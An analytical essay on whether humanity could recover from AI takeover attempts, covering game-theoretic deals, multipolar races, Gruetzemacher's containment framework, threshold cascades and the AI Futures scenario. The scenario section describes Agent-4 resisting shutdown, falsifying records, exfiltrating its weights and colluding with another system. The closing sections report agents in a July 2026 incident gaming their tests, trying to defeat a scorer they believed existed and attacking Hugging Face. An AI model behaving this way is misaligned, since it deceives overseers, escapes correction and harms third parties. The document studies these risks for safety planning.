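An AI system might also leave people alone because it gains more from peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, treat people and AI systems as two players that can each attack or ignore the other. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000 units of value. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. The numbers are arbitrary, but their order makes this another prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

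Salib and Goldstein think that present law puts people and capable misaligned systems in this position. A company owns its AI systems and may delete or retrain them, and it has good reason to if they pursue the wrong goals. Threatening such a system with punishment adds little deterrence, because it already expects to lose everything.

They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations do. A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful takeover. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine. In the model, each trade earns each side only 3 units, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the game. After about 1,700 trades, a side has earned more than the 5,000 units it could have won by attacking.

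Peace and war are then both stable outcomes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each hunt hares alone if they doubt the other. An AI system should trade if it expects people to keep trading, and attack first if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while people could still refuse to, so that the offer is believable.

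War destroys resources, which gives both sides another reason to settle. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can then expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. The terms get worse for people as AI systems get stronger. If the AI systems had a 90% chance of winning and the war destroyed only 5% of resources, they could expect 85.5% from fighting and would reject any deal that left people with more than 14.5%. A peace on those terms would avoid a massacre, but people might no longer be in control.

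*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a paperclip-making system of roughly human ability. If the system stole or used violence, people might catch it and switch it off, and it would make no more paperclips. If the law let it own property, it could earn money and buy paperclips instead. AI systems might also want to protect property law because they will need its protection once newer models outdo them. Similarly, people of working age could easily take the savings of everyone over 80, but that would set a bad precedent for their own old age.

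Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that changing what the law allows AI systems to do does not remove their incentive to break it. A system that can own property makes more paperclips than one that cannot, but one that can also secretly start a pandemic might make even more. Byrnes imagines a system that would double its wealth in expectation if the people it works with fell ill and died. It might take the risk even with a 40% chance of getting caught. Barnett relies on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war. In Byrnes's example, the settlement would be extortion. People would pay the system not to release the disease, and it could demand more five minutes later.

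Byrnes also points out that AI systems could reach a settlement that excludes people, since all of them might gain by agreeing to wipe out humanity and divide what it owns. This is the most serious objection to relying on trade, because AI systems that are better at making and keeping bargains could make this one more easily.

People could offer an AI system a reward for informing on the others. One informer is enough to expose a conspiracy, and people can back their promises with courts, while conspirators must rely on partners who are already planning to break the law. Human revolutionaries often turn on one another for much the same reason. A system with limited wants might accept a fairly small reward, and a few people with money could offer it without waiting for the whole world to agree.

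There are good reasons to doubt that this would be enough. The conspirators could each keep some means of defending themselves after the takeover, so that none had to trust the others' promises. A system that wanted as much as possible might ask for more than people would give. If several systems much cleverer than people accused one another, people might not be able to tell which was honest.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not restrain a system that could win while losing almost nothing and needed nothing people could supply. They also oppose letting AI systems copy themselves freely, because large numbers of cooperating copies could upset the balance. However, companies already run models in large numbers, and AI systems do not have the legal rights the argument requires. The argument is therefore better read as a proposal for preventing takeover attempts than as a reason to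 expect recovery from one in the next few years.

### Are people safer with many AI systems than with one?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare a future with one dominant superintelligence to one with many. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be on people's side. People could then join coalitions, as small countries do, and keep some influence even though most systems did not care about them.

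This works only if the chances are largely independent. If a shared training method meant that nearly all of the systems had human values or nearly none did, having many of them would carry the same risk as having one.

Two AI systems fighting over power stations or farmland could also destroy what people need to live, even if neither was trying to harm people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognize that a long and indecisive conflict might leave humanity as a "civilian casualty", and that if such conflicts were likely enough, relying on a single system could be safer. On balance, they still tentatively prefer many systems. In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) reaches the same conclusion after considering a worst case in which competing AI systems enslave people while they are useful and later let them die of famine or disease.

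Both comparisons concern a world in which AI systems already hold most of the power. A world with many systems could be much safer than one with a single system and still give people no way to regain control. Rivalry matters most for recovery before AI systems gain that much power, while people still run enough of the world to take advantage of it.

There may also be little time in which several systems are evenly matched. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which the first capable system tries to disable the second before it can defend itself. The first system wins if

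$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defence time}$$

where the lag is how far the second system is behind. The time that a system takes to become capable drops out, because it is the same for both. In one of their examples, the average lag is 60 units of time, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, so a single system almost certainly wins. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%.

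Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that many systems would be safer than one, but they lean towards expecting conditions that favour a single winner. In computer security, an attacker may need only one weakness that the defender has missed, so attackers have an advantage at least until defenders invest enough to find nearly every weakness. Wu is more doubtful that a lead brings control. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the United States did not test a bomb until 1945, and having the bomb first did not let it rule the world. A rival also needs only enough strength to resist, which is usually easier to acquire than enough to dominate.

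Close competition between AI companies would shorten the lag. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which a later section examines, two companies are only one month behind the leader. By the inequality above, their systems would still survive only if the attack by the leader's AI took longer than that month plus the time needed to build a defence.

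## The case that recovery depends on preparation

Christiano's scenario assumes that society depends heavily on AI systems, and the rivalry models assume some probability that those systems defeat humanity. People can change both the dependence and the probability before an attack. Gruetzemacher's emergency-response framework of May 2026 develops this view in detail. He wrote it because most research on AI risk concerns prevention, and he regards it as a first attempt.

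### Hostile and accidental loss of control

Gruetzemacher divides the incidents that people could still reverse into two kinds. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to control it. In accidental loss of control, the systems have become too fast or too necessary to stop, even though none of them opposes human control. Automated agents might compete for electricity or cash and use it up before anyone could step in. Over years, people might also hand over so much work that they lose the skills to do it themselves and cannot agree to switch the systems off.

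Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, because breaking the connection between two runaway trading systems stops the runaway, whereas a hostile system that loses one connection will look for another. Circuit-breakers are automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast or shut down a nuclear reactor when its readings leave the safe range. They act without permission, and operators can reset them quickly. If someone tampers with one, it should disconnect the system rather than leave it running.

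Against a hostile system, he recommends escalation, an idea borrowed from nuclear strategy. Leaders would agree beforehand on a series of increasingly severe steps and on who may order each one. They would keep every step in force until they had verified that the threat was gone. Circuit-breakers face little political resistance and companies could install many of them now, but escalation requires the kind of legal powers that governments reserve for national security.

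### Five dependencies and three classes of response

Both methods work by cutting off what an AI system runs on: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. Gruetzemacher thinks a system needs all five to operate worldwide but might survive in one region with only some of them. They are listed roughly in order of how much a shutdown would harm people, from closing a data centre, which hurts its customers, to cutting the power, which endangers almost everyone.

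He then sorts responses into three classes by how much of this infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | What responders do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Act locally, within a single data centre at most | A company finds one of its agents spreading malicious software and shuts it down |
| 1 | Restrict important infrastructure | Governments close cloud regions, cut network links and disable robots |
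| 2 | Shut down critical infrastructure on a wide scale | Governments cut power across whole countries to stop an imminent takeover |

The July incident would count as Class 0, since OpenAI ended it by stopping its own test runs. A Class 0 incident can still do serious damage, because malicious software keeps spreading after the AI system that wrote it has been switched off. Gruetzemacher expects most incidents to involve either one data centre or a great many. A system that has escaped its first data centre will probably have spread widely, so the response may have to go straight from local measures to national ones.

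He proposes that leaders use each class of containment only when an incident's damage is about as large as the damage that containment would do. In practice, they will rarely be sure that the threat is real. Let $p$ be the probability that it is, $D$ the damage that a shutdown would then prevent, and $C$ the damage that the shutdown would cause. Ordering it makes sense if

$$pD > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{D}$$

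For example, if a shutdown would cost \$1 trillion and could prevent \$5 trillion of damage, leaders should order it once they are more than 20% sure of the threat.

Gruetzemacher is not quite consistent about whether Class 2 measures should ever be automatic. In his summary, he lists international shutdowns as Class 2 circuit-breakers, but in the main text he says circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable at that level because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. He allows an exception for incidents that have left people unable to carry out containment, when an automatic shutdown with an extreme threshold could act in their place.

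### A swarm, an entrenched system and an accident

To match responses to incidents, Gruetzemacher sorts hostile systems by how capable they are and accidents by how fast they unfold. He also sorts both by entrenchment, meaning how deeply AI has become embedded in infrastructure.

| | Little entrenchment | Deep entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile, very capable** | A system that has just escaped and still depends on computers that responders can identify | A "rogue AI" that has prepared for attempts to contain it |
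| **Hostile, less capable** | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is easy to contain | A swarm of self-copying agents spread across cloud services and household devices |
| **Accidental, fast** | A chain reaction among AI systems, like a flash crash in a stock market | Systems in several industries that reinforce one another's behaviour without planning to |
| **Accidental, slow** | A partial failure with a clear way back | A gradual loss of human skills and oversight |

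The swarm and the rogue AI are both deeply entrenched, for different reasons. Responders struggle to remove the swarm because its agents, though individually unsophisticated, are so numerous and widespread. A single rogue system may be hard to remove because people need the services it runs.

Suppose a swarm begins to spread in the same week that a rogue system in a country's electricity network begins its takeover attempt. The swarm is easier to see, so responders might split up the computer networks to stop it from spreading. But engineers who lose their remote connections to power stations then depend even more on the software inside them, which the rogue system controls. If responders remove that software first, they may cause blackouts that slow efforts to clear the swarm. Gruetzemacher doesn't discuss this case, but his framework suggests that responders should put people in physical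 control of the power stations before splitting the networks, and should usually deal with the more capable system first, because it can make better use of any delay.

Several attacks can also justify a response that none of them would justify alone. If a network shutdown would cost \$1 trillion and each of two attacks would do \$0.7 trillion of damage, the shutdown is worth ordering only if it stops both. Officials in two countries who each see only one attack might both decide to wait. A joint response therefore needs someone who can see all the attacks and knows which infrastructure they share.

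Accidents and hostile acts may also occur together. A hostile system might disrupt a payment network, and ordinary purchasing agents might react by cancelling fuel deliveries. A circuit-breaker could halt the purchasing agents, but if operators reset it quickly, the hostile system could set it off again. After several halts, managers might turn the circuit-breaker off. If they instead treated every failure as hostile, they could keep harmless and necessary systems offline for weeks. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he gives no method for telling accidents from hostile acts during an incident. He does propose restarting systems in a limited "safe mode" until engineers have checked them. This would be a reasonable compromise, because systems would still stop automatically but would be restarted as carefully as if an opponent might still be present.

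### Closing off the routes to permanent loss

Gruetzemacher's first kind of resilience is meant to keep regaining control from becoming impossible, because no response plan would help after that. Experts would list every way an AI system could put itself permanently beyond human control, and engineers would then change the conditions that make each one possible. If a change succeeded, recovery would be extremely costly but no longer impossible.

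He gives two examples. Robots could be built to need regular permission from computers under human control, and to stop working without it. The check would be in the hardware, where new software could not remove it. Large power stations and grids could keep a physical way to shut down quickly that no cyberattack can bypass, and restarting them could require two people on site to prove who they are. Governments could also monitor equipment used to engineer viruses, since many takeover scenarios depend on a new disease.

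These measures would do more against a joint attack than discovering one attacker's plan would, because every attacker that relies on robots would lose them when the permission ran out. The measures would also be a huge undertaking. A single factory producing robots without the check would leave a gap, and Gruetzemacher says it is unclear which organisation could manage such a programme. He describes resilience as politically easy, but that fits the first few measures better than the whole list.

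### Limits that bind even a superintelligence

The engineering approach depends on the claim that people can build defences against an opponent far cleverer than themselves, which Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute. Gruetzemacher takes this claim from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In a 2025 RAND working paper, Geist and Moon looked for things that even a superintelligent computer could not do. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, proposes basing security on such limits, which come from the difficulty of some calculations, information theory and the physical world. They present this as a hypothesis for engineers to test.

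In their example, Alice wants to send Bob a message that an AI system called AIvan is trying to read. As they imagine AIvan growing more capable, the defenders take their secret keys offline, shield their equipment so that it leaks no radio signals and adopt stronger codes. Finally they use a one-time pad, a list of random numbers as long as the message. Alice shifts each letter by the next number on the list, and Bob, who has the same list, shifts it back. If AIvan intercepts six letters, one possible list turns them into ATTACK, another turns them into RETIRE, and all lists are equally likely. In symbols,

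$$P(\text{message} \mid \text{intercepted letters}) = P(\text{message})$$

AIvan can learn only the message's length, however clever it is, because the letters contain no other information about the message. This holds only if the list is truly random, stays secret and is never used twice.

AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in some physical processes, tiny errors grow until the forecast is useless. If an error doubles every second, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends useful prediction by only about ten seconds. A takeover plan with many steps would therefore need to allow for surprises, although a fast system could also adjust its plan as it went along.

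Sceptics have good replies. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in another supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, that the laws of physics allow minds tens of thousands of times faster than ours, and that human groups have often won with much smaller advantages. At 10,000 times human speed, a system would do a year's thinking in under an hour. But a limit on one task can be useful even if intelligence has no nearby limit, since even a system that fast cannot send data through a cable that somebody has removed.

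Another objection concerns codes that rely on difficult calculations. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that results about computational difficulty mostly concern methods that must solve every case of a problem. An attacker needs to solve only the case it faces. This objection does not apply to the one-time pad, but most of the codes that protect banks and websites lack the same guarantee.

Defenders also cannot count on a universal test for whether an AI system is safe to release or reconnect. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) derives this limit from a classic mathematical result about computers, that no program can correctly predict what every other program will do. People use phones and computers every day without such a test, but they have no comparable experience with superintelligence.

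### Must defenders cover every route?

Defenders have to anticipate every way into a system, because an attacker needs only one. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) discusses a strong version of this objection, which holds that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that would give an attacker control of something vital, and that a superintelligent agent will find it. Even systems carefully separated from the internet can be breached. The Stuxnet virus damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a portable drive.

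The objection is strongest for complicated software. A hand-operated switch with no software has far fewer places for a hidden flaw, which is why Gruetzemacher wants physical controls at the points where failure would be permanent. Defenders who cannot close every route still benefit if the remaining routes are risky for the attacker. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each layer of defence to slow the attacker and increase its chance of being noticed. This protects physical systems better than digital ones, where an attacker can try many approaches quickly and in parallel.

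Persuasion is the most obvious way around a physical barrier. In informal games that Yudkowsky organised, he played an AI confined to a box and another person played its guard. Some guards let him out and others did not, so a determined guard is not a complete defence. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and that approaching the wrong person may expose the attacker. They recommend requiring several people to authorise any dangerous action.

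A rough calculation shows how much it can help to require several keyholders at each site. Suppose each person an AI system approaches has a 30% chance of agreeing to help, a 20% chance of reporting it and a 50% chance of refusing but keeping quiet. The system tries one site after another until it succeeds or someone reports it. If each site has one keyholder, its chance of success is $0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2)$, or 60%. If each site has three keyholders and all must agree, it succeeds at a given site 2.7% of the time and someone reports it 27.8% of the time. Its overall chance of success falls to $0.027 / (0.027 + 0.278)$, or about 9%.

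These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the keyholders decide independently, but a forged order from their commander might fool all three. An attacker also doesn't need to persuade anyone if it can threaten a city's water supply until the government orders the keyholders to comply. But persuading someone doesn't necessarily give an AI system control. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* treats the main question as whether persuasion can quickly give an AI system authority over something vital. Society can make that harder by limiting the authority any one official holds.

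### Making a shutdown survivable

Leaders may have a working shutdown switch and still not dare to use it. Gruetzemacher's second kind of resilience is meant to reduce the harm from Class 1 and Class 2 containment, mainly through reserves and backup arrangements for food, medicine and power. If the \$1 trillion shutdown in the earlier example cost only \$250 billion, leaders could justify it when they were 5% sure of the threat instead of 20%. They could then act earlier, while the attackers were weaker.

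Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their findings. He is also sceptical of existing government plans, which the public mostly cannot examine. If shutdowns were easier, leaders might order more of them on false alarms. That risk is worth accepting if each shutdown does little harm, but it makes a safe way to restart more important.

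### Would resilience deter an attack?

Gruetzemacher also claims that these preparations could discourage AI systems from attempting takeover. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 20 and a failed attempt at zero. It gains by attacking if its chance of success is above 20%. Defences that reduce that chance from 30% to 10% would deter it, provided it believes that people would use them. This is another reason to make shutdowns survivable, since few opponents would believe that people would carry out a shutdown that would kill millions of their own.

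Deterrence fails if the system has nothing to lose by attacking, and Gruetzemacher accepts that systems expecting to be replaced may take large risks. Better defences would make an attack by such a system, or by the slow improver in the rivalry model, more likely to fail, but would not prevent the attempt.

The preparations could bring an attack forward. If a government announced that every power station would have new physical controls in five years, a system that had planned to wait ten might decide to act in four. Several systems could decide this at the same time. Governments could reduce the danger by protecting the most important sites first and saying little about the schedule, but secrecy weakens deterrence, which works only on systems that know about the defences. Resilience is therefore easier to justify as a way to survive attacks than as a way to prevent them.

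### Preparing for ordinary accidents

Few governments or companies will spend heavily on defences against an event that has never happened. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects "normal AI accidents", which would give them a more ordinary reason to invest in resilience. The term is based on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail however carefully people run them. Jackson describes four futures, ranging from one in which occasional small accidents barely reduce AI's benefits to one in which the damage far exceeds those benefits. All four stop short of human extinction, and he thinks resilience would be worthwhile in each.

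It could even help a country overtake the one that developed advanced AI first. Suppose AI brings each of two countries benefits worth 100 a year, and accidents cost the leader 98, so the leader gains 2 a year. A second country adopts AI five years later but keeps its accident costs 5% lower, the difference Jackson uses in his illustration. It gains about 7 a year, and its total gains pass the leader's about two years after it starts. If accidents cost the leader 102, the leader loses 2 a year while the second country gains about 3. The advantage is this large only because costs nearly equal benefits. If accidents cost the leader only 20, the second country would need about 400 years to catch up with the same 5% difference.

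Jackson compares AI accidents to fires and recommends firebreaks that keep a small accident from spreading. For example, a company can limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour. Data centre operators can learn to switch off one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off all the others. Infrastructure operators can keep older or manual ways of working, even though these cost money to maintain and are less efficient.

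Manual fallbacks would be useful after an accident or a takeover attempt. Limits on an agent's orders and permissions are less dependable against a hostile system, which may look for a way to remove them. Many companies lack even these limits. In a 2026 Deloitte survey cited by Jackson, only one in five firms already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a related case, advising the United States government to focus on avoiding strategic disaster and keeping its options open, whatever course AI development takes.

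### Weak links and missing alarms

One country's preparations may achieve little if an AI system can keep running in another. Gruetzemacher concedes that no nation could contain a widely distributed system without getting foreign cooperation or violating other countries' sovereignty, and that many of his measures would have limited effect unless governments around the world adopted them. Jackson describes the same weakness among companies. A firm may decide not to pay for protection if it expects a careless supplier to expose it to trouble anyway. After September 11, 2001, researchers urged businesses to solve this problem by working together, and Jackson adds that governments could lead.

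Partial hardening helps recovery even though it cannot prevent every attack. If one region can keep its water, food and government working without AI systems or foreign networks, people there can help others rebuild. Partial hardening is much less useful against a new disease or a weapon that crosses borders. For those dangers, a local fallback cannot replace controls in every country that has the equipment to make them.

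The framework also largely leaves out detection and verification, the first two steps of any response. Gruetzemacher lists this among its main limitations but argues that the response should still work when both are poor. That is plausible for circuit-breakers, since a safety device on the electricity grid disconnects equipment when the frequency goes wrong, whatever the cause. It is much less plausible for Class 2, where he calls for extremely high confidence before anyone cuts the power and admits that leaders may be unable to reach that confidence quickly.

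Governments are not close to filling the gap. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, they have no common framework for analysing loss of control incidents, and experts have not agreed on which AI capabilities could lead to them. A country could therefore have protected power stations, full food stores and a clear chain of command, and still not know when to use them.

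## Would several AI systems act at the same time and stay allied?

A well-prepared government could cope much more easily with one AI system attacking alone than with most of the world's AI systems attacking together. Whether other systems would join an attack depends partly on what each expects the rest to do. Those that joined would also need a reason to stay allied until they had defeated humanity.

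### Two stable states

In his talk, Christiano describes two equilibria, situations in which no single AI system gains by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs. In one, people are basically in control, and every system behaves because it expects the others to crush it if it rebels. In the other, people have lost control, and the systems don't deter one another because each knows that the rest are rebelling too. The systems could have the same goals and abilities in both equilibria and differ only in what they expect one another to do.

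The 20% cut-off from the earlier deterrence example shows how it can be stable for all the systems to cooperate or for all of them to attack. Suppose each of 100 systems attacks only if it sees more than a 20% chance of success, and each system taking part adds one percentage point to that chance. A system does better by cooperating if it would be attacking alone, since its chance of success would be only 1%. If the other 99 are attacking, it does better by joining them, because its help makes success certain. It switches to attacking when 20 others are attacking, because joining them would raise the chance to 21%.

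Christiano adds that the peaceful state becomes less stable as takeover gets easier. If each system added five percentage points instead of one, a system would join when as few as four others were attacking.

A war or another outside shock could end the peaceful state, and disorder could lead to more disorder. A few systems might misbehave because they thought a takeover would probably succeed. As the world grew stranger, others might conclude that people were losing control and seize whatever they could. Systems could also deliberately signal to one another that it was time to act.

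### A chain of 100 systems

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of riots that shows how much can depend on one participant. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. Someone with a threshold of zero will start a riot alone.

Suppose that each of 100 AI systems will join an attack once a certain number of others are attacking, and that these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The system with threshold 0 attacks first. The system with threshold 1 then joins, which brings in the system with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are attacking. If the system with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first system would still attack, but no others would join.

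In general, let $F(n)$ be the number of systems whose threshold is $n$ or lower. If $n$ systems are attacking now, $F(n)$ will be attacking at the next step, and the attack stops growing when

$$F(n) = n$$

In the original group, $F(n) = n + 1$ at every step up to 99, so one more system is always ready to join. In the altered group, $F(1) = 1$, so no second system joins and the chain stops. Small changes elsewhere have equally large effects.

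| Situation | Systems that end up attacking |
|---|---|
| Thresholds run from 0 to 99 | 100 |
| The system with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead | 1 |
| The same altered group, after a war lowers every threshold above zero by one | 100 |
| The original group, after developers remove the system with threshold 50 | 50 |

This makes simultaneous attempts very hard to predict. A developer who tested each system alone would see 99 of the 100 behave well in both the original group and the altered one. The systems' average willingness to rebel would not help much either, since the two groups' averages differ by one hundredth of a point. Past events could also mislead, because a lone attack that no other system joined might mean that the others are safe, or that one of them needed a single extra ally.

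The model leaves out people's response. If people stop the first attacker before the next system notices it, the number attacking never reaches two. The model also assumes that every system can see how many others are attacking. Real systems would often have to guess the number, and could guess too high or too low.

Copies of a single model would probably have similar thresholds. If all 100 systems had a threshold of 20, none would start, and 19 unrelated malfunctions would not set off the rest. But a convincing false report that 20 were already attacking could make all 100 attack at once. Systems with more varied thresholds are more likely to include one that acts early, such as one that expects rivals to replace it, and people could learn from its failure.

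Developers may unintentionally remove those early attempts. When an audience member asked Christiano whether AI systems might take over one country first, he replied that it depends on what the systems want. A system that would be happy to control one computer for 30 seconds would produce small, local failures, which would be valuable evidence. The danger is that developers would simply train systems not to repeat these failures, and that some systems would learn only that anything bad they do has to be big. In the threshold model, this training raises the lowest thresholds without changing what the systems want, so the small attacks disappear and people cannot tell whether the systems are still dangerous.

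### How an alliance could hold: the AI Futures scenario

AI systems with different goals would have to trust one another as well as act at the same time. The most detailed account of how they might build that trust is *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is a variation on the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, with two main changes. The leading American company, OpenBrain, is only one month ahead, and its misaligned system, Agent-4, resists when the company tries to shut it down. Compared with *AI 2027*, the scenario also assumes that making AI systems trustworthy is slightly easier, that the US government reacts somewhat more competently, and that AI persuasion matters more. It is set in 2027, although that is not the group's median forecast for superhuman AI.

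In September, researchers at OpenBrain find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. Agent-4 expects to lose its position, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. The Chinese company DeepCent asks its own system, Deep-1, to study the stolen copy. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and it distrusts both Agent-4 and the people at DeepCent, but it decides to cooperate with Agent-4. The two systems merge hundreds of thousands of their copies into a single organisation in which each system depends on the other. Agent-4 gains computers and an ally, and Deep-1 gains technical knowledge that soon makes it nearly as capable as Agent-4. DeepCent renames the improved system Deep-2.

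Meanwhile, the US government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a mostly trustworthy system from the rival company Elaris Labs, to examine each other. Agent-4 has altered its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president has Agent-4 shut down anyway. China freezes its copies of Agent-4 too, but the system has already sent its weights to computers in other parts of the world.

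In November, Agent-4 arranges for its weights to leak across the internet and contacts political leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and promises that they can switch it off at any time. The United States threatens sanctions and offers to share 15% of its AI computing power among governments that let inspectors search their data centres for Agent-4. Its closest allies and some other countries accept. More than a dozen refuse, including Russia, India and Brazil, and begin to use Agent-4. As tensions rise, many governments put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles, and it secretly gains access to military software elsewhere.

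Even then, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, and most of that chance depends on turning people against one another. In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The United States retaliates against Iran but goes no further. The two systems conclude that they probably cannot provoke a large enough war, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. In return for leaving Earth alone, Deep-2 would get 50% of the rest of the universe and Agent-4 would get 25%. Elara-3 would manage the remaining 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies.

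The White House accepts. Governments sign a public treaty limiting AI and shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for the first few months, which throws the economy into disarray. The three AI systems design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and the division of space, which is known only to the highest levels of the US government. In later decades the Chinese government falls and countries join a world government led by the United States. People settle other galaxies, but three-quarters of the universe is closed to them forever.

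People escape a war of extermination, but this hardly counts as recovery, because nobody defeats or removes the misaligned systems. People's freedom on Earth depends on an agreement that AI systems negotiated and another AI system enforces, and most of the governments that signed the treaty do not know its real terms. This outcome is a milder form of the settlement Byrnes feared, in which AI systems bargain over what belongs to people.

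The scenario's main author says the allies stay together because they are weak. Each would like to cooperate for as long as that helps and then betray the other once it can seize power alone, but neither ever can, because the United States is stronger than both. In the earlier example of two allied systems, striking first was worth one percentage point more than waiting. In this scenario, striking first would leave the winner alone against a stronger opponent. Such an alliance is most stable while people are still strong, and it should weaken as the allies get closer to winning.

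The deal with the United States needs a different guarantee, because Elara-3 could soon become powerful enough to break it. Shutting down data centres and cutting the fast cables between chips provides a temporary guarantee, since inspectors can see whether it has happened. Consensus-1 then acts like a government that stops neighbours from robbing each other. The AI systems can trust Consensus-1 because they designed it. Most human leaders accept it because they misunderstand it and have few alternatives to war. The early verification measures work only because people invested in them beforehand.

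The author thinks that close competition between companies has mixed effects. Companies spend less on safety when they fear falling behind, but when there are more of them, one is more likely to build a trustworthy system. They also release powerful products earlier, and in the story a medical software failure that kills four patients alerts the public to the danger. Elara-3 has far more computing power because it has human support, but its opponents can lie, break laws and cause harm without asking anyone's permission. The author believes these opponents would have taken over if they had had more time.

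A scenario shows that a series of events can fit together, but it isn't evidence that those events are likely. Each added detail makes the whole series less probable. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. The author says that the treaty could just as plausibly have collapsed into world war, and that he followed the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to work out. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finds the events a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, but says similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

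### How agents coordinated in July 2026

In the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents organised themselves on a large scale. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times.

Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness, but this was impossible for many of the programs. Within four hours, according to a summary of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the work. They did not simply submit these answers, because they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat it, and attacked Hugging Face partly hoping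 to learn how it worked.

The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as interested in shared equipment or passwords. Only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely.

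Once the attack began, the agents behaved somewhat like the systems in the threshold model. About 20% took part until one agent confirmed that a way into Hugging Face's servers worked, and then the share climbed past 90%. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Both the example of other agents and proof that the attack could succeed mattered. In the model, that proof would have lowered many agents' thresholds at once.

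Some agents also risked their own chance of passing by running experiments whose results might help the others. Coordinators recruited agents that were nearly out of computing time or thought they had already failed, and sometimes pressured them. One agent with plenty of computing time left hesitated, then decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrificing itself was rational. Agents with little to lose were easy to recruit, so systems facing replacement would also be promising allies in a takeover attempt.

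One agent became a leader without anyone at OpenAI assigning it that role. It sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents divided up jobs and gave one another the right to veto risky steps. When one agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, it first asked the group for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first obeyed, even though their group was breaking into a company.

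Coordination often failed as well. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to wait. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages with codes that others could check, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Early on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all 11 that the investigators' AI model had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then dropped sharply, but so many ordinary agents had stopped too that we can't tell from this case whether such a group depends on its leaders.

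The agents were still trying to pass a test, not to take over, and some held back from doing more damage. One could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, though it continued the attack. The investigators did not study whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. One investigator, writing in Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless called the attack "a major warning shot".

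### What copies can show about rivals

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal OpenAI model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale. The agents shared a developer and were working on similar tasks. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages too short for an outsider to make much sense of, possibly because the sender and the reader were so alike.

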